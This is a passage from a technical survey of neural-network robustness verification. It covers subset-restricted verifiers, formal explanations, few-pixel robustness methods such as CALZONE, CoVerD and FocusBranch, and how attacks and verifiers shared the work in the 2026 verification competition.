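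Ruan and colleagues tested seven convolutional networks with 5 to 19 layers on MNIST images reduced to 14 × 14 pixels. They chose four groups of eight pixels by hand and let each pixel in a group take any value from black to white. They used DeepGO to show that, for one image of a 0, changing one of the groups could lower the first network's confidence from 99.95%, but never below 74.36%. No other class could then exceed 25.64%, so no change to those eight pixels could alter the classification. For an image of a 9, changes to another group could lower a different network's confidence to 1.8%, and that network then classified the image as an 8.

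Ruan and colleagues describe the problem as NP-complete in the number of changed input dimensions, rather than the number of hidden neurons, and present this as lower complexity. They also state that DeepGO's performance does not depend on network size. On six small networks with two inputs, its running time did not consistently increase with the number of neurons. DeepGO took 1.8 seconds with 1,000 neurons and 6.8 seconds with 500.

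The complexity claim needs correcting. NP-completeness describes how hard a problem is as its whole description grows, so it does not imply that the problem is easy when few inputs vary. The hardness proof by Ruan and colleagues, like the SAT ReLU benchmark, uses one input per Boolean variable and therefore does not settle the case of few inputs. To show that the problem is in NP, they guess which inputs to change and in what order, then search over one input at a time, which can miss a minimum that requires changing two inputs together. Nesting the searches avoids that error, but the number of runs then grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

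Network size still affects the running time, because a larger network takes longer to run and K can grow exponentially with the number of layers. Froese and colleagues showed that verification is NP-hard even with a single input if depth is unlimited. DeepGO is therefore practical when few inputs vary and K is moderate. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) likewise describes it as limited by the number of dimensions perturbed.

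DeepGO can also lose its guarantee when it replaces K with an estimate to converge faster. The estimate is the steepest slope between neighbouring tested points, multiplied by a factor greater than 1. Ruan and colleagues show that it exceeds the true constant in the limit of infinitely many tests, but the search stops after finitely many. Suppose the margin is 1 at both ends of a segment and negative somewhere between. The first estimated slope is zero, so the lower bound is 1, the same as the upper bound, and the search would stop with a false proof. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023) uses the same kind of estimate. For a proof after finitely many tests, K has to come from a valid bound on the network.

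### A complete verifier with the other inputs fixed

A complete verifier needs no grid and no Lipschitz constant. To restrict it to S, the user sets both the lower and upper limits of every other input to that input's original value. The verifier then treats those inputs as constants, and a "holds" verdict covers every value of the inputs in S.

Fixing inputs also makes bounding easier. Under an ℓ∞ bound of ε, the input to a first-layer ReLU with weights aᵢ can move by at most ε times the sum of |aᵢ| over the free inputs S. Freeing fewer inputs narrows this range, so fewer ReLUs are ambiguous and the verifier usually has fewer cases to split.

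The VGGNET-16 benchmark shows that verification over a fixed subset of inputs can work on large networks. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) describes the original properties, which let anywhere from one pixel to more than 95,000 input values change. A fault in the program that read the specifications prevented tests in which every value could change. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) reports that the properties had been extended to all 150,528 values.

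In the 2026 results that Ladner and colleagues report, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties. Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each. No tool found a counterexample. The benchmark uses randomly chosen pixels, so these proofs don't show that the network would withstand an attacker who picks the most sensitive pixels.

The Collins Aerospace benchmark, Collins RUL, has smaller networks and three kinds of property. Robustness properties let 2 to 16 inputs vary, monotonicity properties concern shifts of 5% to 20% from a given input, and "if-then" properties require the predicted remaining life to stay within a given range when the inputs stay within given ranges. Of the 62 instances, 45 hold and 17 do not, and seven tools solved them all. Of the other tools, CORA proved all 45 true properties but found none of the counterexamples, while SobolBox, which relies on sampling, found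 all 17 counterexamples but proved only one property.

These results do not show how verdicts or running times change with the number of free inputs. Ladner and colleagues list times by instance number, without saying how many inputs are free in each, and their Collins RUL totals combine all three kinds of property. On the first 15 VGGNET-16 instances, α,β-CROWN took about 9 seconds for most and 26 seconds for the slowest. Most of those 9 seconds may go to computing bounds once through such a large network.

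Adding inputs to S, with the same ε, only enlarges the restricted region, so the verdict can change from "holds" to "violated" but never the reverse. If a user adds the pixels of a 784-pixel image to S one at a time in a fixed order, the verdict changes at most once, and a binary search can find that point with about ten calls to a complete verifier. Running times may not rise steadily as S grows, because a larger region may contain a counterexample that is easy to find.

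### Inputs that suffice for a decision

A proof on S also shows that the inputs outside S are sufficient for the decision, because no permitted change to S can alter the class while those inputs keep their original values. In the original toy network, with the coefficient 3, the property holds when only x1 varies, so keeping x2 at 0 guarantees the classification for every x1 in [−1, 1].

Researchers in formal explainability use such sets of fixed inputs to explain a network's decisions. *VeriX* (2022) presents an algorithm that starts with every input fixed and goes through them one by one. For each input, a verifier checks whether the class would stay the same if this input could vary together with all those already freed. If the verifier proves that it would, the algorithm frees the input; otherwise the input stays fixed. The inputs still fixed at the end form the explanation.

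If the verifier is sound, the fixed inputs are always sufficient. When it returns "unknown", the algorithm keeps an input fixed that it might have been able to free, so the explanation may be larger than necessary. If the verifier is also complete and always finishes, freeing any of the remaining fixed inputs would allow a counterexample. *VeriX* calls such an explanation optimal, but it is only a local optimum, since checking the inputs in a different order might give a smaller set.

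The algorithm calls the verifier once per input dimension, so a 784-pixel image takes 784 calls. For VGGNET-16, 150,528 calls at 9 seconds each would take more than two weeks. Testing dimensions in groups can take fewer calls, because one proof can free a whole group.

*Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) produces smaller explanations than *VeriX*, computes them faster, and suggests running parts of the computation in parallel. It cites *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, in which Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva also compute explanations from a series of robustness checks. De Palma and Urban also work on faster verified explanations, and defined the restricted region B_S for this purpose.

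These explanations depend on the permitted changes. A set of pixels may be sufficient when the others can change by 0.05 but insufficient when they can change by 0.1. A failed search for a counterexample cannot replace the verifier, because if the search missed one, the algorithm would free an input that it should have kept fixed.

### Why separate proofs do not combine

Suppose a verifier proves that no change to S alters the class, and then proves the same for another subset, T. Changing inputs in both subsets at once may still cause a failure. The toy network shows this if its coefficient is 1.6:

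m(x1, x2) = 1 − 0.4·x1 − 1.6·max(0, x2 − 0.5).

Let S = {1} and T = {2}, with both ranges still [−1, 1].

| Inputs that may vary | Lowest margin | Where | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 only | 0.6 | (1, 0) | holds |
| x2 only | 0.2 | (0, 1) | holds |
| x1 and x2 | −0.2 | (1, 1) | violated |

Both proofs are correct, but each covers only a line segment through the original input, and the counterexample lies on neither segment. In this example, *VeriX* frees whichever of x1 and x2 it tries first and keeps the other as the explanation, so the explanation depends on the order.

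In this network the effects of the two inputs add up. Varying x1 lowers the margin by at most 0.4 and varying x2 by at most 0.8, so varying both lowers it by at most 1.2, which is more than the original margin of 1. When effects add up like this, the joint result follows from the sizes of the reductions but not from the two "holds" verdicts alone.

Inputs can also interact. With the same ranges and the original input at (0, 0), the margin 1 − 2·max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) stays at 1 when either input varies alone, but falls to −1 at (1, 1). Even the exact reductions from the separate proofs do not reveal this drop, because both are zero. Lipschitz constants for x1 and x2 would combine correctly if they held throughout the square, because they would then bound the effect of each input at every value of the other.

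DLV has the same problem because it checks its groups of dimensions one at a time, assuming they are independent. The table above shows that separate checks can miss a counterexample even when effects are additive, which is a simple form of independence. To cover joint changes to S and T, a verifier has to let all the inputs in both subsets vary together.

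## Can a verifier cover every small subset of input dimensions?

To prove few-pixel robustness, a verifier has to rule out failures for every choice of t pixels. An attacker can give each chosen pixel any valid value, so a black pixel can become white.

The region for this property is a union of restricted regions, one for each set of t pixels. A 28 × 28 image has 784 pixels, so for t = 5 the number of sets is

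784 × 783 × 782 × 781 × 780 / 120 ≈ 2.4 × 10¹².

*Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) describes a run in which bounding the margin for one set of pixels took about 16 milliseconds on a GPU. The table shows how long one GPU would need to check every set at that rate.

| Pixels changed (t) | Sets of t pixels | Time at 16 ms each |
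|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80 million | 15 days |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 8 years |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10¹² | 1,200 years |
| 6 | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ | 160,000 years |

Robustness to changes in a few pixels and robustness to small changes in all pixels need separate proofs, because neither implies the other. Suppose an image has 784 pixels, all starting at 0 and able to rise to 1, and the margin is 1 minus 0.01 times the sum of the pixel values. Changing any five pixels lowers the margin by at most 0.05, but raising every pixel by 0.13 lowers it by about 1.02 and causes a failure. If the margin is instead 1 − 2·x1, where x1 is the first pixel, raising every pixel by 0.1 leaves the margin at 0.8, but raising the first pixel alone to 1 lowers it to −1.

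### Covering many subsets with one proof

A network that keeps its classification for all values of 30 particular pixels also keeps it when only five of them change. One proof over the 30 pixels therefore replaces 142,506 separate proofs, one for each set of five.

A covering design is a collection of pixel sets, or blocks, such that every set of t pixels lies inside at least one block. Take the four pixels {1, 3, 7, 8} and t = 2. There are six pairs, and three blocks contain them all:

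- {1, 3, 7} contains the pairs 1–3, 1–7 and 3–7.
- {1, 3, 8} contains 1–3, 1–8 and 3–8.
- {3, 7, 8} contains 3–7, 3–8 and 7–8.

Proving the property on each block is enough, because an attacker who may change two pixels must pick one of the six pairs, and some block contains that pair. Proofs for separate blocks do not show that the property holds when pixels from all of those blocks change at once, but this is not needed here because every permitted combination lies within a single block.

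Suppose the four pixels start at 0, can rise to 1, and give a margin of 1 − 0.3·(x1 + x3 + x7 + x8). Changing a whole block lowers the margin by at most 0.9, so all three proofs succeed and establish the property for every pair. Raising all four pixels to 1 would make the margin −0.2, but this attacker can't change all four.

A failed block doesn't settle whether the network is robust to two-pixel changes. If the coefficient is 0.4 instead of 0.3, changing all three pixels in a block lowers the margin to −0.2, so no sound verifier can prove any block robust. Yet the network is robust to two-pixel changes, because they never lower the margin below 0.2. The counterexamples in the blocks are real, but they all change three pixels. With an incomplete verifier, a block may also fail because the bound is loose. In both cases the verifier has to check smaller sets.

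### CALZONE

CALZONE, which Yuval Shapira, Eran Avneri and Dana Drachsler-Cohen published in 2023, turned this idea into a complete verifier. It does most of its verification with GPUPoly, an incomplete verifier that propagates linear bounds on a GPU. A larger block of pixels covers more subsets, but GPUPoly is less likely to verify it. CALZONE first runs GPUPoly on 400 random pixel sets of each size up to 99 to estimate its success rate and running time at each size. It then uses these estimates to choose a decreasing series of block sizes, ending at t, that should minimise the total time.

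CALZONE then covers the image with blocks of the largest chosen size and takes them one at a time.

- If GPUPoly proves a block, CALZONE discards it.
- If GPUPoly fails on a block of more than t pixels, CALZONE refines the block, which means replacing it with a covering of its pixels by smaller blocks.
- If GPUPoly fails on a block of exactly t pixels, a MILP solver settles it. A counterexample in such a block changes at most t pixels, so it disproves few-pixel robustness.

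When no blocks remain, CALZONE has proved the property.

CALZONE's main weakness is the size of its first covering. Nobody knows the smallest possible covering for most combinations of image size, block size and t, and CALZONE relies on general constructions that produce large ones. The number of blocks in its coverings of 784 pixels averages 4 times the best general lower bound for t = 4 and 8.4 times for t = 5. For t = 5, CALZONE often fails to finish within five hours.

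### Blocks of varying size

Finite geometry provides much smaller coverings, but only for certain numbers of points. A small example is the Fano plane, which has seven points, here labelled A to G, and seven lines of three points each:

ABC, ADF, AEG, BDG, BEF, CDE and CFG.

Every pair of points lies on exactly one line, so seven blocks cover all 21 pairs without repeating any. None of the suitable geometries has exactly 784 points.

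CoVerD, the successor that Shapira and colleagues introduced in 2024, starts from a larger geometry, assigns each pixel to a random point, and deletes all the other points from the blocks. For instance, keeping only points A to D of the Fano plane leaves ABC, AD, BD, CD and three single-point blocks. CoVerD can skip the single-point blocks because they contain no pair, and the other four blocks still cover all six pairs.

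The resulting blocks differ in size, which reduces the number needed. A block of 40 pixels contains 91,390 sets of four and a block of 28 contains 20,475, an average of about 55,900. A block of 34 pixels, their average size, contains 46,376. If every block had 34 pixels, covering all sets of four would take at least 337,000 blocks. One of CoVerD's coverings has 292,561 blocks, with an average size of 34.1 pixels.

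CoVerD has many geometries to choose from, and building them all would take too much time and memory. Shapira and colleagues prove that the mean and variance of the block sizes do not depend on which points the verifier keeps. If the geometry has v' points and k' points per block, and the image has v pixels, the mean is v·k'/v'. CoVerD can therefore approximate the number N_k of blocks of each size k with a bell curve and predict the total time as

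Σ N_k · (time to bound a block + share of blocks that fail × time to refine one).

The times and failure shares come from random samples, as in CALZONE, and depend on k.

In one run, on a fully connected MNIST network with t = 4, CoVerD considered 50 candidate coverings. The table compares two of them.

| | Covering A | Covering B |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 292,561 | 137,561 |
| Mean block size | 34.1 | 41.3 |
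| Share GPUPoly proves at about that size | 94% | 66% |
| Predicted time | 21.2 minutes | 27.9 minutes |

CoVerD selected covering A, even though it has twice as many blocks, because fewer of them would need refining. After about a minute of planning, the analysis took 23.5 minutes on eight GPUs and called GPUPoly 659,326 times to cover 15.6 billion sets of four pixels. GPUPoly proved every branch before the blocks shrank below eight pixels, so the MILP solver never ran.

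On robust images, CoVerD was on average 2.8 times as fast as CALZONE for t = 4 and 5.1 times as fast for t = 5. In harder tests with five or six pixels, it finished 73% of cases within five hours, and some of its six-pixel proofs took less than 42 minutes. Colour images were harder. A three-pixel proof on a small CIFAR-10 network took an average of 5.8 million GPUPoly calls and 1,934 MILP calls, while six-pixel proofs on a small convolutional MNIST network took about as many GPUPoly calls and no MILP calls.

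### Bounds over the few-pixel set itself

CALZONE and CoVerD give GPUPoly a box in which every pixel of the block may change at once, although the attacker can change only t of them. Using that limit gives a tighter bound. Linear bound propagation produces a linear function of the pixels that bounds the margin from below. The verifier computes how far each pixel alone could lower this function, and subtracts only the t largest reductions. In the four-pixel example with the coefficient 0.4, the box bound is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, while the tighter bound is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The tighter bound proves the property for all six pairs in one step, which even the box bounds on the three blocks failed to do.

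Earlier work had used this top-t rule for greyscale inputs between 0 and 1. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, extended it to colour images and other input ranges, and showed how it relates to the shape of the few-pixel set. That set is not convex, because a point halfway between two permitted images may differ from the original in too many pixels. Its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it, includes those points.

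For greyscale images, let δᵢ be the change to pixel i as a fraction of the largest change possible in that direction. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen prove that the convex hull consists of all valid images with

δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δᵥ ≤ t.

For t = 1, the convex hull includes an image with two pixels each moved halfway to white. A linear function has the same minimum over a set as over its convex hull, so the top-t rule gives the exact minimum over both. Any remaining looseness comes from the straight lines that bound each ReLU.

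The rule can fail on robust networks because a proof by linear bounds over the whole few-pixel set also covers the set's convex hull. For t = 5, the hull includes images in which all 784 pixels move by 5/784 of their range, so the verifier has to prove more than the property requires.

The hull's limit on the sum and its limits on individual pixels both matter. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen give the example 2·y1 − 3·y2 + 7·y3 at the point (−0.3, 0, 0.65), where it equals 3.95. Each input ranges over [−1, 1] and at most two may change. Changing one input at a time can lower the function by at most 1.4, 3 and 11.55, respectively. The box bound subtracts all three and gives −12, while the top-t rule subtracts only the two largest and gives −10.6. With only the limit on the sum, an attacker could use the whole budget to push the third input beyond its valid range, and the bound would fall to −19.15.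 In high dimensions, dropping the individual limits adds almost no volume to the hull but makes the bounds far worse. In tests with five or six pixels, the bounds without those limits were worse than even the plain box bound.

The top-t rule proves little when used alone over the whole image. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen ran it on the first 100 test images for each of eight networks, allowing only one pixel to change, and compared the results with CALZONE's exact answers.

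| Network | Correctly classified | Robust to one pixel | Proved by the top-t rule alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 99 | 97 | 94 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 98 | 95 | 36 |
| MNIST, small convolutional, PGD-trained | 94 | 93 | 57 |
| MNIST, medium convolutional, PGD-trained | 99 | 94 | 43 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 97 | 94 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, small convolutional, PGD-trained | 83 | 75 | 0 |
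| Fashion-MNIST, medium convolutional, PGD-trained | 86 | 83 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, PGD-trained | 70 | 61 | 0 |

The rule proved 230 of 692 robust cases. (Fashion-MNIST contains greyscale images of clothing, the same size as MNIST's digits.)

The rule is much more useful inside CoVerD, because each block has at most 200 pixels. The rule lets GPUPoly prove larger blocks, so CoVerD needs fewer of them. On CoVerD's hardest benchmarks, CoVerD with the rule was between 1.24 and 7.07 times as fast as CoVerD alone, with a geometric mean of 3.16. With six pixels allowed to vary on a small convolutional MNIST network, one image that had timed out at five hours took between one and two hours.

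### FocusBranch

CoVerD fixes all t positions in a block from the start, whereas *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, November 2026) can fix only some of them and leave the others free to be anywhere in the image.

It represents each case as a node (S, l), where S is a set of pixels called the focus set and l is a level. The node contains every image in which at most t pixels change, with at most t − l of them outside S. For example, in an eight-pixel image with t = 4, the node ({1, 3, 7, 8}, 2) allows at most two changed pixels outside the focus set. It therefore includes changes to pixels 1, 3, 5 and 6, where only 5 and 6 are outside, but not changes to 2, 4, 5 and 7, where 2, 4 and 5 are outside.

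To bound a node, FocusBranch adapts the top-t rule by taking the l pixels in S that could lower the linear function most, then the t − l remaining pixels, in or outside S, that could lower it most. Suppose the four most damaging pixels in the example are 2, 4, 5 and 6. The ordinary rule would subtract all four reductions, but the node allows only two changes outside S. FocusBranch therefore subtracts the two largest reductions among pixels in S and the two largest among all remaining pixels, which gives a tighter bound.

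If the bound is not positive, FocusBranch splits the node in one of two ways, depending on the size of the focus set.

- A super node has more than l pixels in S. FocusBranch replaces S with the blocks of a covering design for sets of l pixels. The node ({1, 3, 7, 8}, 2) becomes three nodes with the focus sets {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8}, all still at level 2.
- A concrete node has exactly l pixels in S. FocusBranch adds one more pixel and raises the level by one. In an eight-pixel image, ({1, 3}, 2) becomes six nodes at level 3, one for each other pixel.

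Proving a node at a low level can save a lot of work. With 784 pixels and t = 5, a level-1 node whose focus set is a single pixel covers all 15.5 billion sets of five that include that pixel. If the bound succeeds for every pixel, 784 proofs cover every set of five. FocusBranch also drops a concrete node if it has already proved any node that contains it. For example, after a proof for pixels {1, 3}, it doesn't need to check {1, 3, 5}.

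Before it starts, FocusBranch samples nodes at each level, with many focus-set sizes, to measure how often its bound succeeds and how long the bound takes to compute. It then predicts the running time for each possible starting level and picks the fastest plan. Starting at level t reproduces CoVerD with the top-t rule.

A concrete node at level t permits changes to exactly the t pixels in S, so FocusBranch can't split it further. If the bound fails there, a MILP solver searches for a counterexample using Tjeng and colleagues' encoding.

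Deng and colleagues prove two theorems about this procedure:

- If the MILP solver is sound and FocusBranch returns "verified", the network is robust to changes in t pixels.
- If the MILP solver is sound and complete and the network is robust, FocusBranch returns "verified".

The branching must end because every split either shrinks the focus set or raises the level. If the network is not robust, a sound and complete solver will therefore eventually return a counterexample. FocusBranch needs this solver to be complete because its own bounds can't settle every node. The theorems also assume exact arithmetic and unlimited time.

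FocusBranch needed the MILP solver in only 206 of its 2,799 proofs (7.4%) across all the experiments. The theorems also hold with α,β-CROWN in place of the MILP solver, but this change made FocusBranch about ten times slower in a test on the smallest network.

Deng and colleagues excluded auto_LiRPA, a library with its own version of the top-t rule, from their comparison because it reported some images as verified despite known counterexamples. The method is sound, but the library's few-pixel code assumes every input lies between 0 and 1, and some of the networks take rescaled inputs.

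### Results at five pixels

Deng and colleagues tested 11 networks with three to six pixels, using 100 images for each network and a limit of 30 minutes per image on four GPUs. They report success as a share of "candidates". A candidate is an image that the network classifies correctly and for which nobody has yet found a counterexample within t pixels. The percentages therefore leave out images already known to fail, but some candidates may still have undiscovered counterexamples. At five pixels, the results were:

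| | Fully connected | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 6 | 5 |
| Neurons per network | 384 to 1,536 | 3,604 to 4,504 |
| Candidates | 421 | 319 |
| Proved by FocusBranch | 367 (87.2%) | 274 (85.9%) |
| Proved by CoVerD with the top-t rule | 179 (42.5%) | 196 (61.4%) |
| Proved by CoVerD alone | 1 | 99 |
| Average time of a FocusBranch proof | 75 seconds | 151 seconds |

The improvement has different causes in the two groups. On fully connected networks, FocusBranch started below level t in 290 of its 367 proofs, so much of the improvement came from the new nodes. On convolutional networks, it started below level t in only 1 of 274 proofs, which Deng and colleagues attribute to the small filters in these networks. A linear bound on a filter's output depends on only a few pixels, and an attacker who can still change even one pixel anywhere will choose one of those, so the bounds at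 low-level nodes are loose.

The gain on convolutional networks comes mainly from bounding many nodes at once on a GPU (batching), which CoVerD does not do. When Deng and colleagues turned off all parallel processing and reran the harder tests on one GPU, FocusBranch proved 292 fully connected cases to CoVerD's 197, but only 140 convolutional cases to CoVerD's 155. CoVerD used the top-t rule in this test too. Results near the time limit vary between runs. On one network, FocusBranch proved 15 cases in one run and 18 in another, while CoVerD proved 18 and then 12.

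A MILP solver can also handle the whole problem at once. One way is to give each pixel a binary variable sᵢ, allow the pixel to change only if sᵢ = 1, and require the sᵢ to sum to at most t. Over all four values of t, a pure MILP formulation proved 1,245 cases on the fully connected networks, compared with 1,599 for FocusBranch and 1,235 for CoVerD with the top-t rule. So on these small networks, only FocusBranch gave covering designs an advantage over a general solver. On convolutional networks, the MILP formulation proved no cases.

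Deng and colleagues tested FocusBranch on two harder networks, using ten images for each and allowing only three pixels to change. On a convolutional MNIST network with 34,688 neurons, FocusBranch proved 8 of 9 candidates robust in an average of 13 minutes, with a one-hour limit. The CIFAR-10 network, with 4,852 neurons, classified nine of its ten images correctly, and four of those had known three-pixel counterexamples. FocusBranch proved four of the remaining five robust in an average of 302 seconds and timed out on the last. Three colour pixels amount to nine input dimensions, and Deng and colleagues report that the bounds were already loose enough to make FocusBranch rely heavily on the MILP solver.

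### The gap between attacks and proofs

The same experiments show how many images remain undecided after both an attack and a verifier have run. For the 11 networks with the full set of tests, Deng and colleagues ran the sparse attack σ-zero, then added counterexamples that verifiers had found. Of the 1,058 correctly classified images, the candidates are those with no known counterexample. The candidates without a proof are still undecided.

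| Pixels changed (t) | Known counterexample | Proved robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 118 | 940 | 0 |
| 4 | 209 | 839 | 10 |
| 5 | 318 | 641 | 99 |
| 6 | 412 | 367 | 279 |

At three pixels, the combination settled every image. At five, it left 9% undecided, so between 61% and 70% of correctly classified images are robust. At six, the range is 35% to 61%. Counting every image without a known counterexample as robust would give the top of each range.

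The gap varies widely between networks. On one convolutional MNIST network, FocusBranch proved all 67 candidates at five pixels, so exactly 67 of the 94 images the network classifies correctly are robust. On a Fashion-MNIST network with about 25% more neurons, it proved only 4 of 47 candidates at six pixels and left the other 43 undecided.

An undecided image may be robust but too slow to verify, or it may have a counterexample that nobody has found. Stronger attacks could resolve some of these cases. σ-zero was the only dedicated attack in these tests, and other sparse attacks have broken more images than it has in comparisons on colour images. FocusBranch is slow to find counterexamples because it works through all the nodes at one level before going deeper, and the MILP solver runs only at the last level. The published counts combine counterexamples from σ-zero with those from verifiers,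 so readers cannot tell from them how many σ-zero missed, even at three pixels, where every answer is known.

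## How much does a quick search settle before a complete verifier runs?

Most complete verifiers begin with a quick search for counterexamples. If it finds one, the verifier can report "violated" without computing any bounds. FocusBranch instead leaves the search until its last level.

### Search, cheap bounds, then splitting

The usual pipeline has three stages:

1. A search such as PGD looks for a counterexample in the full region.
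2. An incomplete method tries to prove the property over the whole region at once.
3. Branch and bound handles whatever the first two stages leave unsettled.

Tools differ in how they combine the search with the proof. Ladner and colleagues describe how NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, first runs the network on a fixed number of sampled inputs, then tries increasingly exact methods of computing its possible outputs. Agate runs its attack and its branch and bound in parallel, so a failed search does not delay the proof.

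The quick search can only settle properties that are false. If the property holds, the search adds to the running time and the verifier still has to do all its other work. The competition's running times for ACAS Xu show how much time a successful search can save. The property holds in 49 of the first 55 instances and is false in the other six. The table gives the times in seconds for three tools, including Bright, a branch-and-bound verifier from the University of Kent.

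| Tool | Six false properties | 49 true properties |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0.3 to 0.5 | mostly 1.5 to 2.5 |
| Bright | 0.3 to 0.4 on five, 49 on one | 11 to 99 |
| NeuralSAT | 0.1 to 0.6 on three, 17 on two, no answer on one | 11 to 31 |

The answers that took less than a second probably came from a quick search for counterexamples. When that search failed, Bright and NeuralSAT took about as long to disprove a property as to prove one. A successful search therefore saved Bright at least ten seconds per instance, but it saved α,β-CROWN only a second or two because that verifier's later stages are fast on these networks.

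### Searching inside each subproblem

A verifier can also repeat the search after every split, as Charon does in *Optimization and Abstraction* (Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues, 2019). Charon uses gradient descent to look for the lowest margin in the region. If the lowest margin it finds is positive, it tries to prove the property with an incomplete method. If the proof fails, it cuts the region in two and runs both steps on each half.

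Splitting helps the proof because bounds are tighter on smaller regions. It also helps the search, because each half gives gradient descent a new starting point. In the toy network, with margin 1 − 0.4·x1 − 3·max(0, x2 − 0.5), a search from the centre of the square gets stuck at (1, 0). Suppose the verifier always halves the range of x2 and starts each search at the centre of the new region:

- For x2 between −1 and 0, the lower bound is 0.6, so the property holds there.
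- For x2 between 0 and 1, the search starts at x2 = 0.5. The gradient for x2 is still zero there if the program treats the ReLU's slope at zero as zero, so the search fails again, and the bound of −0.9 is inconclusive.
- For x2 between 0 and 0.5, the property holds.
- For x2 between 0.5 and 1, the search starts at x2 = 0.75, where the gradient is (−0.4, −3), and it reaches the counterexample at (1, 1).

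The same search therefore fails twice and succeeds on its third useful start, without any change to its step size or number of steps.

Charon also uses the results of failed searches. The lowest point found helps determine which bounding method it tries and where it cuts the region. Anderson and colleagues tuned these decision rules on a set of training problems instead of writing them by hand. They used Bayesian optimisation, a method for adjusting settings when each trial takes a lot of computation.

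Charon's guarantee is slightly weaker than completeness. Its "holds" verdicts are sound, but a counterexample it reports may not be a true one, only within a chosen tolerance δ of one. This tolerance lets the procedure finish even when the minimum margin is exactly zero.

Anderson and colleagues report that Charon solved 2.6 times as many benchmarks as ReluVal and 16.6 times as many as Reluplex. The tools also differ in how they compute bounds and split regions, so these ratios do not measure what the repeated search contributed.

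*Eager Falsification for Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Guo, Wan and colleagues, 2021) reports a comparison that changes only one part of the verifier. Its method treats each wrong class as a separate property. For example, a ten-digit classifier is robust on an image of a 7 if no permitted change makes the classifier label it as any of the other nine digits. This gives nine properties, and one failure disproves robustness. The method sends the property that seems most likely to fail to the verifier first, and stops at the first failure.

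The runner-up class at the original image is not always the best one to try first. Suppose the network scores 7 one point above 1 and two points above 9, but the permitted changes can reduce the lead over 1 by only half a point and the lead over 9 by three points. Then 9 is the better class to try first. Guo and colleagues therefore estimate the scores over all permitted inputs, by passing formulas written in terms of the inputs through the network, and order the classes by these estimates.

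They added this ordering to four existing verifiers, MIPVerify, Neurify, DeepZ and DeepPoly, and compared each with its original version. The largest speedup was 218-fold, for perturbations in what they call a reasonable range. If the network is robust, the ordering saves nothing, because the verifier still has to prove all nine properties. The method changes only the order of the work, so it does not affect the underlying verifier's soundness or completeness.

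Guo and colleagues measure the benefit of checking the most promising output classes first, not the benefit of adding PGD to a verifier. Their method is closer to a dimension ranking, except that it eventually checks every class, so a poor ranking can slow the search but can't make it miss a counterexample.

### SuperSimple and SobolBox in the 2026 competition

The best current measure of what the first two stages can settle comes from SuperSimple, which Konstantin Kaulen entered in the 2026 competition as a baseline. It runs PGD and then two versions of linear bound propagation, without splitting, and returns "unknown" if these don't settle the property.

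SuperSimple found 85% as many violations as α,β-CROWN (1,007 compared with 1,182) but proved only 27% as many properties (544 compared with 1,982). n2v, which also includes a PGD search, shows a similar imbalance, with 1,045 violations and 632 proofs.

The totals combine benchmarks with very different results. SuperSimple has no listed result on eight of the 24 regular-track benchmarks, and these eight account for 95 of the 175 violations by which it trails α,β-CROWN. Ladner and colleagues leave a tool out of a benchmark's results if it timed out on every instance. By contrast, safeNLP raises SuperSimple's total, supplying 662 of its 1,007 violations. The table shows how the comparison changes when these benchmarks are left out.

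| Benchmarks counted | Violations: SuperSimple / α,β-CROWN | Proofs: SuperSimple / α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 | 1,007 / 1,182 (85%) | 544 / 1,982 (27%) |
| The 16 on which SuperSimple has results | 1,007 / 1,087 (93%) | 544 / 1,607 (34%) |
| The same, without SoundnessBench | 1,007 / 1,042 (97%) | 533 / 1,593 (33%) |
| The same, without SoundnessBench or safeNLP | 345 / 380 (91%) | 372 / 1,175 (32%) |

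PGD finds more than 90% of the known violations on most benchmarks that SuperSimple can handle, while bounds without splitting give about a third of the proofs. The share of instances left for branch and bound varies by benchmark. On MalBeWare, a set of malware classifiers, SuperSimple settled 149 of 150 instances. On ACAS Xu, it found 38 of 47 violations but only 54 of 139 proofs.

These percentages probably favour search slightly too much, because they count only violations that α,β-CROWN found, and some of the 209 instances it left unsolved may have counterexamples that no tool found. SuperSimple also received 14 penalties, all on the SAT ReLU benchmark, for false proofs or invalid counterexamples. It ran on a machine with 64 virtual processors and no GPU, while α,β-CROWN ran on an equally priced machine with a GPU. This difference may account for some of SuperSimple's timeouts.

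SobolBox searches without gradients. It first tests points from a Sobol sequence, which cover the region more evenly than random samples. If none is a counterexample, it picks the points with the most extreme outputs and improves them with two optimisation methods. Particle swarm optimisation moves many points at once towards the best ones found so far, and the second method makes local improvements to a single point. SobolBox then searches near the results for changes of class.

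SobolBox found 355 violations on 11 benchmarks, where α,β-CROWN found 827. Nearly all of the gap comes from safeNLP, where SobolBox found 203 of 662. On the other benchmarks it found 152 of 165, or 92%. Each safeNLP instance had a 20-second limit, and SobolBox often took more than a minute to finish on ACAS Xu, so its low count on safeNLP may reflect its speed more than its ability to find counterexamples.

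SuperSimple's PGD and SobolBox can both vary every input that the property allows to vary, so their results do not measure restricted search. A search over five pixels might miss many of the 1,007 violations, or it might find a few that PGD missed, but no entry in the competition tests this.

### How benchmark designers change the share of violations

α,β-CROWN disproved 37% of the properties it settled in 2026. This does not mean that 37% of the robustness properties in practice are false, because several benchmark designers chose their instances by first running an attack or a cheap verifier.

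- For the ViT benchmark, the designers ran PGD with 1,000 restarts of 100 steps and removed the images on which it succeeded. No tool found a violation among the 200 instances that remained.
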